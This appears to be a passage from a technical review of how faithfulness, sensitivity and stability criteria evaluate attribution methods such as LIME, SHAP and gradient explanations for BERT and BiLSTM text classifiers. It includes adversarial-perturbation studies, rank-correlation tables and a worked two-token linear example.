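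Burger and colleagues measured this effect without changing the text. They used 1,000 to 7,000 copies to explain documents from three datasets and compared the results with those from LIME's default of 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two datasets of short texts, but only 71.5% on IMDB reviews, which have about 230 tokens. They conclude that using 500 copies, as ExplainFooler does, greatly overstates LIME's instability. Yin and colleagues chose between 100, 200, 500 and 800 copies, so they estimated about 120 weights for a Yelp review from at most 800 copies. Their search makes the problem worse, because LIME draws new copies for every candidate text and the search keeps the candidate with the least favourable result, as it does for the random explainer.

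Burger and colleagues then built their own attack, XAIFooler, to measure how much instability altering the text adds. They object to ExplainFooler swapping top-ranked words because replacing an important word naturally changes the explanation. The same objection applies to Yin and colleagues' search, which begins with the most important token. XAIFooler leaves the top-ranked words alone and changes at most 10% of the others, or three words in a short text. In one example, a patient describes a skin rash and joint pain. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in the importance ranking without changing the predicted diagnosis.

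For BERT on IMDB, the five most important words before and after compare as follows:

| | Share of the top five that remains | Spearman correlation of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| LIME run again on the same text | 83% | 0.52 |
| Random swaps | 80% | 0.42 |
| XAIFooler | 72% | 0.31 |

The top five lose 28 percentage points under attack, and 17 of those are lost without any change to the text, even with the 4,500 copies that Burger and colleagues used. The attack has an effect, but a stability score for LIME means little without this baseline.

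Attacks may still underestimate how unstable explanations can become. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that earlier attacks on LIME mostly copied the search used by TextFooler, an algorithm for changing a text classifier's prediction, and explores alternatives for text. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) also addresses the accuracy of stability estimates for text. A better search would lower the measured stability of any explanation method it was applied to, though not necessarily equally.

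An unstable method can still be accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compares LIME with SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, models simple enough that the correct importance scores are known. LIME was the least stable of the three but the most accurate.

### Guarantees instead of attacks

A failed attack doesn't prove that a method is stable. That takes an upper bound on how much the explanation can change. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives one for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs:

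$$\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x')\rVert \le \frac{G}{2\sigma}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Here $G$ is the largest gradient the model can have and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. More noise gives a stronger guarantee, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of input features.

The proof isn't specific to text, and a rough calculation suggests that it would guarantee little for text. Two averaged gradients can't differ by more than $2G$, so the bound is informative only if the inputs are less than $4\sigma$ apart. If a synonym swap moves one of BERT's embeddings by a distance $D$, then $\sigma$ has to exceed $D/4$. Noise of that size in each of the 768 entries moves every token's embedding by about $7D$. The guarantee would therefore apply to gradients averaged over inputs much further from the original than the contrast example is.

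A bound on the scores also doesn't protect their order. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, show an image for which one altered explanation was closer to the original than another by the usual distance, yet shared only 36% of its top 50 features, compared with 92% for the other. They therefore work with the gap $h_{ij}$ between the scores of a top feature $i$ and a lower-ranked feature $j$. For changes of size up to $\epsilon$, they prove that the average gap $\Theta_{ij}$ along the way satisfies

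$$\Theta_{ij} \;\ge\; h_{ij} - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\lVert H_i - H_j\rVert$$

where $H_i$ describes how fast feature $i$'s score changes as the input moves. Their training method, R2ET, widens the gaps and reduces these rates of change. Because the bound concerns an average, two features can still trade places on individual inputs. Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a table of data and an image. Like the training-based repairs for removal tests, it doesn't help with a model already in use.

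*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that models whose output changes smoothly tend to have stable explanations. This implies that training a model to resist attacks should also stabilise its explanations if it makes the output smoother, but the ExplainFooler results don't show this effect. On SST-2, the hardened BERT had less stable explanations than DistilBERT or RoBERTa. On AG News, its correlation for integrated gradients with up to 10% of words changed was 0.38, against 0.81 for DistilBERT. Sinha and colleagues didn't report results for an ordinary BERT, so the difference could come from the architecture. Alternatively, training against word swaps may keep the prediction constant at the swapped texts without making the model smooth between them.

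## When an explanation ought to change

A stability test treats different explanations for two similar inputs as a fault of the explanation method. Ju and colleagues object that the difference may come from the model. If a classifier reaches the same label for both inputs through different computations, a faithful method has to return different explanations, and the test then penalises it for being accurate. They call this "logic trap 3".

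A classifier can easily give two inputs the same label through different computations, because it reduces a long calculation to one of a few possible outputs. With two classes, even a random computation would give both inputs the same label half the time. Ju and colleagues add that adversarial attacks can reverse a prediction with changes that people barely notice, so a model may process two texts very differently even if they look alike to a reader.

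### The same label from different words

Because the stability test treats attribution methods as unreliable, Ju and colleagues wanted to observe a model's reasoning without them. They built a classifier in two parts. An extractor reads the whole text and selects 20% of its words for SST-2 and 40% for MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. A second network predicts the label from the selected words alone. If the selection changes, the second network must have used different information. The model was 85.6% accurate on SST-2 and about 66% on MNLI.

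They then adapted the TextFooler attack to search for synonym swaps that kept the label but made the new selection as different as possible from the old one. The F1 score measures the overlap between the two selections, from 0 (no word in common) to 1 (identical). A word and its synonym counted as the same word.

| | 10% of words changed | 20% of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, overlap (F1) | 0.32 | 0.18 |
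| MNLI, same genres as in training, overlap (F1) | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| MNLI, other genres, overlap (F1) | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| SST-2, sentences with no overlap at all | 31.8% | 50.5% |

In the last row, for nearly a third of the SST-2 sentences, changing a tenth of the words made the second network rely on entirely different words to reach the same label. For those sentences, an explanation of the network that stayed the same after the change would be wrong.

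It's less clear how often this happens in an ordinary classifier. BERT processes all the words at once and doesn't have to drop one cue to use another, whereas a slight change in the extractor can switch a word fully on or off. The extractor also processes the whole text, so it could classify the sentiment itself and then select any suitable words. The selection could then change even though the main decision was reached in the same way. The attack also searched for the worst case, so the selection may shift much less under ordinary rewording. Even so, the experiment is a clear case in which similar texts and equal labels do not imply similar reasoning.

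### Limiting the change in the score

Yin and colleagues limit how much the model's score can change, which makes agreement by chance less likely. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two unrelated scores would be within 0.1 of each other 19% of the time.

But classifiers are often very confident, as RoBERTa was on SST-2. Reviews of two different films may share no words and still both get 0.99. They would satisfy the limit even though the model relied on different words in each. For confident predictions, the limit adds little beyond requiring equal labels, so the test relies on the synonym swaps to keep the reasoning the same. Ju and colleagues also used synonym swaps in their experiment, and the selected words changed anyway. A low stability score can therefore come from the model or from the explanation method, and the score doesn't show which.

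Ju and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the instability that comes from the model. They expect a model's reasoning to be more random when it is unsure, so the first is to leave out low-confidence predictions. This doesn't help with the two film reviews, because the model is confident about both. The second is to test explanation methods on models trained to resist adversarial attacks. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit-recognition network with an adversarially trained one. The max-sensitivity of GradInp, which is the largest change in the explanation under small changes to the input, was 2.32 on the ordinary network and 0.21 on the adversarially trained one. Their main comparison gives 0.56 for the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained one still does much better. Since the method was the same, most of this instability came from the model. However, a good result on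 an adversarially trained model doesn't show that the method is reliable on the model someone uses in practice.

### Dividing by the change inside the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour differs. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points, then moved some of the points slightly. The moved points all kept their labels, but the network's internal values for some of them were close to its values for the other class.

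Their solution, relative stability, divides the change in the explanation by a change in the model or its input:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\Phi(x) - \Phi(x')}{\Phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\bigl(D(x,x'),\, \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the explanation of $x$, the division inside the norm applies to each score separately, and $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same label. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. $D$ has three versions. Relative input stability uses the percentage change in the input, relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the model's internal values, and relative output stability uses the change in the model's logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities). Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

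The output version handles confident predictions better than Yin and colleagues' fixed limit on the probability. With two classes, a drop in probability from 0.999 to 0.9 changes the difference between the logits by 4.7, while a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 changes it by only 0.4.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random baseline on tables of credit applicants, criminal defendants and census records, but not on text. They altered each of 100 test points 50 times. SmoothGrad was the most stable method by the representation and output versions of the stability measure, and they report a 12.7% advantage over the other methods.

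Relative stability doesn't fully answer logic trap 3. $D$ is the same for every explanation method on a given pair of inputs, so dividing by it cannot change which method looks more stable on that pair. It can only change which pairs count most, either when the formula picks the worst neighbour or when someone averages over inputs. Dividing by a large internal change also makes any change in the explanation look smaller, including a wrong one.

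Agarwal and colleagues looked inside their neural network partly because its active units can change, but they measured the hidden layer's values before the step that sets negative values to zero. Those values are a linear function of the input, so the distance between them doesn't directly show which units have switched on or off. Dividing by each original score is also risky for text, because most tokens score near zero. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a change of 9, while a fall from 0.7 to 0.1 counts as 0.86, so an irrelevant word can dominate the result.

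*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a distributional analysis instead of these ratios. It also cites a study by Pawlicki of SHAP under three kinds of perturbation. In that study, shuffling feature values affected stability more than adding noise or inserting the median did, so the choice of perturbation matters here as well.

### Explanations that never change

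A fixed left-to-right ranking, which gets a perfect stability score, also gets the best possible value, zero, on all three versions of relative stability.

An explanation method can reflect the input more than the model. Yeh and colleagues checked for this on an image classifier by randomising its final layer, which should change a faithful explanation. Gradient explanations for the original and randomised models had a rank correlation of 0.17 with signs kept and 0.57 with absolute values. Smoothing raised the correlation for absolute values to 0.62. Some similarity is reasonable because the earlier layers were intact, but the higher correlation without signs is a reason for caution about VaGrad, which also discards them.

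### Requiring a change when the decision flips

A test could catch the left-to-right ranking by requiring the explanation to change when the model's decision does. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, by Supriya Manna and Niladri Sett, introduces such a test. It has four steps:

1. Attack the model until its predicted label changes. One attack replaces words with similar words, a second alters characters within words, and a third changes names, places or numbers, which should not affect the label.
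2. Keep the altered text only if the model gives the new label a probability of at least 70%.
3. Explain the model's prediction on each of the two texts.
4. Calculate the distance between the two rankings, and average it over all pairs.

The distance is

$$d = \frac{1 - \tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that can handle lists with different tokens. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, unrelated ones 0.5 on average, and opposite ones 1. Higher counts as more faithful. Manna and Sett present this as a necessary condition, meaning that a method can fail the test and be rejected, but passing doesn't prove that it is faithful.

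They applied it to BERT and DistilBERT on SST-2, AG News and a set of tweets labelled for hate speech. The table gives results for BERT. "Integrated gradients × input" is the usual formula for integrated gradients, while the plain version leaves out the multiplication by the input.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 | Word attack, SST-2 | Character attack, SST-2 | Name attack, SST-2 | Word attack, AG News | Name attack, AG News |
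|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| GradInp | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients, plain | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Manna and Sett conclude that the gradient and plain integrated gradients are not sensitive enough, and that the other four methods do better. But plain integrated gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.58 in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack. A random ranking would score close to that and easily beat the gradient. The test can therefore detect explanations that never change, but not ones that change for no reason.

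The high scores need a different explanation, because a distance of 0.86 means the ranking has nearly reversed. Suppose a linear classifier adds up five words' contributions to "positive": 3.0, 1.0, −0.8, −1.1 and −1.6. The total is 0.5, so it predicts "positive". A synonym then lowers the first contribution to 1.5 and the total to −1.0, so the prediction becomes "negative" with a probability of about 73%. The model works the same way both times. The distance between the two explanations is 0 if both concern "positive", because the words keep their order, but 1 if the second concerns "negative", because every sign flips and the order reverses.

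Manna and Sett define each score as a word's importance for the model's prediction, so the class being explained changes whenever an attack succeeds. With two classes, this change alone reverses the ranking of any method that returns the exact signed contributions. It does not affect a method such as VaGrad, because the gradients of the two class probabilities have equal lengths. If Manna and Sett's gradient method also discards signs, the test may largely measure whether a method's scores are signed.

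The results mostly fit this account. The name attack changes the text least, so it should push signed methods towards 1 and unsigned ones towards 0. On SST-2, LIME, SHAP, GradInp and integrated gradients × input all scored between 0.84 and 0.86 under this attack, and the gradient scored 0.04. On AG News, which has four classes, the explanation for the new class is no longer the old one with its signs reversed, and the scores were less extreme. Plain integrated gradients are an exception, which have signs but stayed near 0.5, perhaps because they are mostly noise. Explaining the same class for both texts would separate the effect of the signs from a real change in the explanation.

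Some of the figures also rest on weak data. The name attack changed fewer than 1% of BERT's predictions on SST-2, or about a dozen sentences at most. On the hate-speech tweets, BERT was only 54% accurate before any attack, so the explanations describe a model that had learned little about the task.

Manna and Sett emphasise how much their test's results differ from those of removal tests. For BERT on SST-2, they combined the results of the three attacks into one ranking of the six methods, and those for comprehensiveness and sufficiency into another. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.66, which is moderate agreement, though six methods are too few to rule out chance. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients × input take the top three places in both. The gradient falls from fourth place to last, which is consistent with the difference coming from missing signs.

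The test's design may partly explain the agreement on LIME and SHAP. Manna and Sett avoided gradient-based attacks because they could bias the comparison between methods. But their word attack starts by deleting each word to measure how much it matters, which resembles how LIME and SHAP compute their scores.

### A bound linking stability and fidelity

Infidelity, the measure that Yeh and colleagues pair with max-sensitivity, is the average squared difference between the fall in the model's score that an explanation predicts and the actual fall:

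$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(x) - (s(x) - s(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The random vector $I$ is the amount subtracted from the input, for example by setting some features to zero. Lower infidelity is better.

Suppose $s = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), and we set the first feature, the second or both to zero with equal probability. In each case, $s$ falls by 1. Occlusion gives both features a score of 1, which predicts the correct fall when one feature is removed but a fall of 2 when both are, so its infidelity is 1/3. Integrated gradients from zero give each feature ½, for an infidelity of 1/6. The best possible scores are ⅔ each, and their infidelity is still 1/9 because no pair of scores gives the correct fall in all three cases.

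The choice of $I$ affects which method does best, as the choice of operator does in a removal test. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is optimal when $I$ makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, and that occlusion is optimal when $I$ removes one feature at a time. A suitable distribution over sets of features yields Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

Their result on stability concerns the worst infidelity among inputs within a distance $r$ of $x$. In slightly simplified notation, it is

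$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert \le r} \text{INFD}(\Phi, x+u) \;\ge\; \left(\frac{A - B - B_I}{2}\right)^2 \qquad \text{if } A > B + B_I$$

Here $A$ is how much the explanation's predictions $I^\top\Phi$ can change as the input moves within this distance, $B$ is how much the model's score can change, and $B_I$ is how much that score can change after $I$ is subtracted from the input. For example, if $A$ is 1.0 and the other two are 0.1 each, the infidelity must reach at least 0.16 somewhere within this distance. An explanation whose predictions change much more than the model's score cannot be accurate throughout the neighbourhood.

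The term $B_I$ is directly relevant to logic trap 3. Yin and colleagues limit the change in the model's score on the complete text, which corresponds to $B$, but they don't check its scores on texts with words removed. If a synonym swap changes those scores but not the score on the complete text, the model may well rely on different words, and the explanation ought to change. A stricter stability test could remove the words at the same positions from the original and the altered text, and keep only pairs for which the score falls by similar amounts. This would take more computation and bring back the out-of-distribution inputs of removal tests, but it would provide the stronger constraint on the model's reasoning that Ju and colleagues ask for.

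Yeh and colleagues show that $A$ is at most the average size of $I$ times the max-sensitivity, but this bound doesn't make max-sensitivity a test of fidelity. Although a low max-sensitivity guarantees a low $A$, a high one doesn't guarantee a high $A$, because the explanation may change in ways that don't affect its predictions for the chosen $I$.

### When more stability costs fidelity

Smoothing improved both stability and fidelity for Yeh and colleagues' gradients on digits. They prove that it lowers infidelity under certain conditions, chiefly that the model's responses to $I$ vary less between neighbouring inputs than the explanation's errors do. (One constant in the theorem has to be below ¼ for the bound to make sense, which is stricter than the condition they state.)

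Averaging over a wider area reduces infidelity only up to a point. On digits, as the area widened from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose. On ImageNet photographs, an explanation designed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity in the comparison, 0.04, but the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. Smoothed integrated gradients had an infidelity of 0.23 and a max-sensitivity of 0.48.

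Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that faithfulness and stability must conflict unless the model is linear. They define an explanation as perfectly faithful if it equals the model's gradient at every input, and as perfectly robust, their word for stable, if it is the same for similar inputs. An explanation can be both only if the gradient doesn't change.

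This seems to contradict the finding that smoothing can improve both because the two papers define fidelity differently. Yeh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function of two variables that depends only on $a$ in some regions and only on $b$ in others. At (20, 11.9), its value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1), its value is 16.1 and its gradient is (0, 1). They consider the first gradient unfaithful because it gives $b$ no weight, even though raising $b$ to 15.9 would raise the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very large area gives each variable a weight of about 0.5. By Tadesse and colleagues' definition, both gradients are perfectly faithful and the average is wrong. Whether the explanation ought to change between these two points therefore depends on how large a change to the input the user is asking about.

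Tadesse and colleagues let users choose the balance by minimising a weighted sum of the losses for each property. A simplified case with two similar inputs shows what this does. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients, and choose explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$ that minimise

$$\lVert E_1 - g_1\rVert^2 + \lVert E_2 - g_2\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert E_1 - E_2\rVert^2$$

The solution satisfies

$$E_1 - E_2 = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{1 + 2\lambda}$$

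With $\lambda = 1$, the difference between the explanations is a third of the difference between the gradients, whether the gradients differ because of noise or because the model has switched to relying on another word.

The right balance between faithfulness and robustness may depend on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, and with robust ones when working out how it would behave on changed inputs. These findings are useful for choosing an explanation, but an explanation can help users without being faithful.

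Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, take a more favourable view of robustness and argue that reproducible and robust interpretability "may ultimately yield faithfulness". Their example is a translation model choosing a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in its training data is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that is active when the model chooses the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no training example can show which. If the neuron is also active for a man who is not a doctor, the explanation "doctor" fails. An explanation that still holds for new inputs is therefore less likely to rest on a coincidence in the original data.

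This is a position paper with a hypothetical example. Lee and colleagues want more than a stable ranking: a claim about the model should keep making correct predictions when the input changes. A left-to-right ranking makes no such prediction, however stable it is. Importance scores can meet this standard only if someone specifies what they predict, such as how far the model's score will fall when a word is removed, and then checks that prediction on both the original and the altered text.

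## Why the criteria rank the same methods differently

Yin and colleagues ran removal, sensitivity and stability tests on the same methods, models and datasets, so their results show directly how often the tests agree.

The criteria can rank methods differently even on a single sentence. A classifier rated "The film's center will not hold." as negative. VaPGD, which ranks tokens by how far an attack moves them, did worse than randomly chosen words on comprehensiveness but came first on sensitivity. Comprehensiveness (higher is better) was 0.450 for integrated gradients, 0.377 for random words and 0.159 for VaPGD. Sensitivity (lower is better) was 0.158 for VaPGD, 0.192 for integrated gradients and 0.252 for random words.

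### The 2022 classification study

The study appeared at a conference in May 2022 and used two small models: BERT-base, with about 110 million parameters, and a BiLSTM with one recurrent layer. Yin and colleagues trained both on SST-2, Yelp reviews, and only the world and business articles from AG News. BERT's accuracy on the three datasets was 90.7%, 95.4% and 96.9%, and the BiLSTM's was 84.2%, 93.3% and 95.9%. For each dataset, they explained 200 test texts, 100 from each class, and averaged the results over three models trained from different random seeds. They removed tokens by replacing them with the padding symbol, and used rationales of 10% to 50% of the text for both the removal and sensitivity tests.

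The results for BERT on SST-2 were as follows, with the best value in each column in bold:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **0.562** | **0.208** | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | **0.208** | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
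| PGDInp | 0.390 | 0.284 | 0.560 | 0.605 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.277 | **0.542** | **0.853** |
| VaGrad | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.367 | 0.820 | 0.351 |
| GradInp | 0.257 | 0.371 | 0.814 | 0.336 |
| Random | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 |

LIME has the highest comprehensiveness, and VaPGD is fifth. But VaPGD is first on both sensitivity and stability, while LIME is fourth on sensitivity and sixth on stability. A reader's choice between the two methods would therefore depend on which criteria they looked at.

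The contrast is sharper on longer texts. For BERT on Yelp, LIME again had the best comprehensiveness (0.511), but its stability was 0.002, so its word rankings for the original and altered reviews were essentially unrelated. For the BiLSTM on Yelp, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.780, while VaPGD's was 0.166, not far above random words (0.035). VaPGD did better on sensitivity, needing a perturbation 63% as large as random words did, compared with 87% for integrated gradients. The most extreme case is VaGrad for the BiLSTM on AG News, which had the second-best sensitivity of all the methods but a comprehensiveness of 0.061, no better than random words (0.062).

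For BERT on SST-2, VaPGD beats VaGrad by only 0.003 on stability and by about as little on sensitivity. Its largest relative lead on sensitivity, about 7%, is for the BiLSTM on AG News. In Yin and colleagues' significance tests for the BiLSTM, VaPGD's lead on sensitivity was significant at the 95% level on Yelp and AG News, but not on SST-2. Its lead on stability was significant at the 90% level on SST-2 and not significant on the other two datasets. The main contrast is therefore between the methods that use the length of a gradient or displacement, VaGrad and VaPGD, and all the others.

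### Rank correlations between the criteria

Yin and colleagues say the criteria correlate only weakly in some cases, but give no coefficients. The table below shows Spearman correlations between the criteria's rankings of the eight methods they tested on both models, excluding the random baseline, calculated from their published averages. A positive value means methods that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the other.

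| Model and dataset | Comprehensiveness and sensitivity | Comprehensiveness and stability | Sensitivity and stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| BERT, AG News | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | −0.74 | −0.52 | 0.38 |
| BiLSTM, Yelp | −0.50 | −0.24 | 0.54 |
| BiLSTM, AG News | −0.50 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Comprehensiveness agrees weakly to moderately with sensitivity on BERT, but the two rankings are negatively correlated on the BiLSTM. Sensitivity and stability agree to some extent in every case. Calculated the same way, the correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency is between 0.62 and 0.97, so the two removal scores agree with each other much better than comprehensiveness agrees with either sensitivity or stability.

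Individual correlations in the table are imprecise. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight methods has a standard deviation of 0.38, and the eight methods here are not independent, since VaGrad and VaPGD are closely related. The correlations also depend on which methods are included. Adding the random baseline, which comes last on every criterion for BERT on SST-2, raises the correlation between comprehensiveness and sensitivity from 0.26 to 0.48.

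LIME strongly affects the middle column. Without LIME, the correlations between comprehensiveness and stability on BERT rise to 0.36, 0.57 and 0.89. Much of the apparent conflict between removal and stability on BERT may therefore be due to the small number of random copies Yin and colleagues used for LIME. The BiLSTM correlations stay negative without LIME, at −0.29, −0.40 and −0.13.

### Later evidence

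There appears to be no direct replication of Yin and colleagues' 2022 study. The closest later work on text classification is Manna and Sett's adversarial sensitivity study, which tested comprehensiveness but not the 2022 study's new sensitivity and stability criteria. Four of its methods seem to match methods in the earlier study, if its gradient is the unsigned one. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness ranks these four in the same order in both studies: LIME, integrated gradients, the gradient and GradInp. This supports the first column of the 2022 results. It is unknown whether the sensitivity and stability columns would look the same on today's much larger models.

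Metrics often disagree in other studies too. Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlate weakly across methods, and that the method that ranks first on one metric often ranks last on another. *DocXEval* (2026) calculated rank correlations between metrics for models that process documents as both text and images. AOPC, the averaged removal score, correlated strongly with four other metrics. Infidelity and a monotonicity measure correlated with none of the others.

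The *DocXEval* results suggest that noise is one cause of disagreement. The two metrics that did not correlate with any other also failed to separate the explanation methods reliably, and a metric that ranks methods almost at random will not agree with any other. Noise can't explain the BiLSTM results in the 2022 study, however. On SST-2, comprehensiveness ranges from 0.196 to 0.609 and sensitivity from 3.420 to 4.500. VaGrad and VaPGD are far from the other methods on both metrics, at the bottom on comprehensiveness and at the top on sensitivity.

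### A model with two tokens

A noise-free linear model with two tokens can reproduce the disagreement exactly. Each token has a two-dimensional embedding $e$ and contributes $w^\top e$ to the predicted class's margin, which is the sum of the two contributions.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $w$ | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Embedding $e$ | (0.2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Contribution $w^\top e$ | 0.6 | 2 |
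| Length of the weight vector | 3 | 1 |
| Fall in the margin when removed | 0.6 | **2** |
| Smallest change that overturns the prediction | **0.87** | 2.6 |

The margin is 2.6. Setting B's embedding to zero lowers the margin by 2, and setting A's to zero lowers it by only 0.6, so removal ranks B first. The model's probability falls from 0.93 to 0.65 without B, or to 0.88 without A. The closed form for linear models gives the smallest change that brings the margin to zero as 2.6/3 = 0.87 for A and 2.6/1 = 2.6 for B, so sensitivity ranks A first.

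Both results are correct. A currently contributes little because most of its embedding lies in the second dimension, which the model ignores. But the model gives A's first dimension a large weight, so moving it from 0.2 to about −0.67 changes A's contribution from slightly positive to −2, which cancels B. As with "hate" in the positive review, sensitivity measures the harm an attacker could do through a token, not what the token contributes now.

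We can write the fall after a removal as

$$w_i^\top e(x_i) = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert e(x_i)\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the weights and the embedding. Sensitivity for a single token depends only on the first factor. The two criteria can therefore disagree when tokens differ in how far their embeddings lie from zero, or in how well these align with the weights. In the example, removal moves B by a distance of 2 and A by about 1, whereas sensitivity compares how far each has to move for the same result.

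The example also lets us predict which methods will do well on each test. Occlusion, GradInp, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, all with a zero baseline, give A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 2, and LIME approximates these values. These occlusion-like methods do well on the removal test, which favours ranking B above A. VaGrad scores A and B in the ratio 3 to 1, and so does VaPGD, because on a linear model its attack moves each token in proportion to the length of its weight vector. Scores based on gradient length therefore do well on the sensitivity test, which favours the opposite ranking. Ancona and colleagues, whose investment example contains the same reversal, name adversarial perturbations as a practical use of local attributions such as the gradient.

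Fel and colleagues state a more general version for sensitivity. No rationale can score better than one that contains every feature altered by the closest adversarial change. A description of the nearest successful attack therefore gets the best possible score on this criterion.

The linear model may also explain why sensitivity and stability tend to agree. Suppose a synonym changes A's embedding from (0.2, 1) to (0.7, 1). The probability rises from 0.93 to 0.98, well within the limit of 0.1 that Yin and colleagues set for BERT. A's contribution rises from 0.6 to 2.1 and overtakes B's. Occlusion correctly reverses its ranking, but the stability test gives it the worst possible correlation, −1. VaGrad keeps the same ranking because the weights haven't changed, so it scores a perfect 1.

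In a strictly linear model, VaGrad ranks positions in the same order for every text. That ranking is as uninformative as a left-to-right one, and a stability test can't detect the problem. Gradients in BERT do depend on the words, but the published results don't show how much of VaGrad's high stability comes from insensitivity to them.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* calls two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if they rank at least one pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness and sensitivity do this with the rationales "A" and "B". The paper argues that such disagreements come from different assumptions about what an explanation is meant to show about the model, which the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify, rather than from errors in measuring a single quantity. The two-token model is consistent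 with this, because both scores are calculated exactly. However, the paper's framework excludes tests that use the model to choose the altered inputs. Sensitivity tests do this in their search, so applying the argument to them goes beyond the paper. The definition also requires only one example, so it doesn't show how often criteria disagree in practice.

### Where the linear account fails

If removing a token means setting its embedding to zero, no ranking can lower a linear model's margin more than GradInp's. If the linear account is right, VaGrad should therefore never beat GradInp on comprehensiveness, apart from small effects of using the padding symbol instead of zeros.

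| Comprehensiveness | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, GradInp | 0.520 | 0.610 | 0.345 |
| BiLSTM, VaGrad | 0.196 | 0.139 | 0.061 |
| BERT, GradInp | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.081 |
| BERT, VaGrad | 0.371 | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The prediction holds by a wide margin on the BiLSTM but fails on BERT for all three datasets. In an example from Yin and colleagues, different methods highlighted largely the same words for the BiLSTM but usually different ones for BERT. Most of the methods would agree completely on a linear model, so the BiLSTM seems to be closer to linear than BERT.

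The account fits BERT's sensitivity results better. VaGrad should be optimal on this test, and it ranks second or third on every dataset, close behind the PGD methods. This is likely because a sensitivity test measures the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the gradient can remain a good guide over a short distance. Removal takes the embedding all the way to its replacement, and the gradient at the original text may be a poor guide to how the output changes over that distance. Removing several tokens at once also adds the effects of interactions between them.

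With a single non-linear unit, VaGrad can fail the sensitivity test as well. Suppose that A's contribution is $3\max(a_1, 0)$ instead of $3a_1$, where $a_1$ is the first entry of its embedding. Units of this form, called ReLUs, are common in networks. At the original text, A still contributes 0.6, its gradient still has length 3, and removing B still reduces the margin more. But A's contribution can no longer fall below zero, so the margin stays at 2 or more however far an attacker moves A. No change to A alone can overturn the prediction, while a change of 2.6 to B still can. Removal and sensitivity now both rank B first, so VaGrad, which still ranks A first, is wrong by both criteria.

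VaPGD could avoid this mistake. With small steps and a large enough perturbation limit, its attack would move A by about 0.2, where the gradient vanishes, and keep moving B until B had moved further than A. The small gap between VaPGD and VaGrad in the 2022 results suggests that such cases rarely affect the top of the ranking on these models, or that the attack did not go far enough to reveal them.

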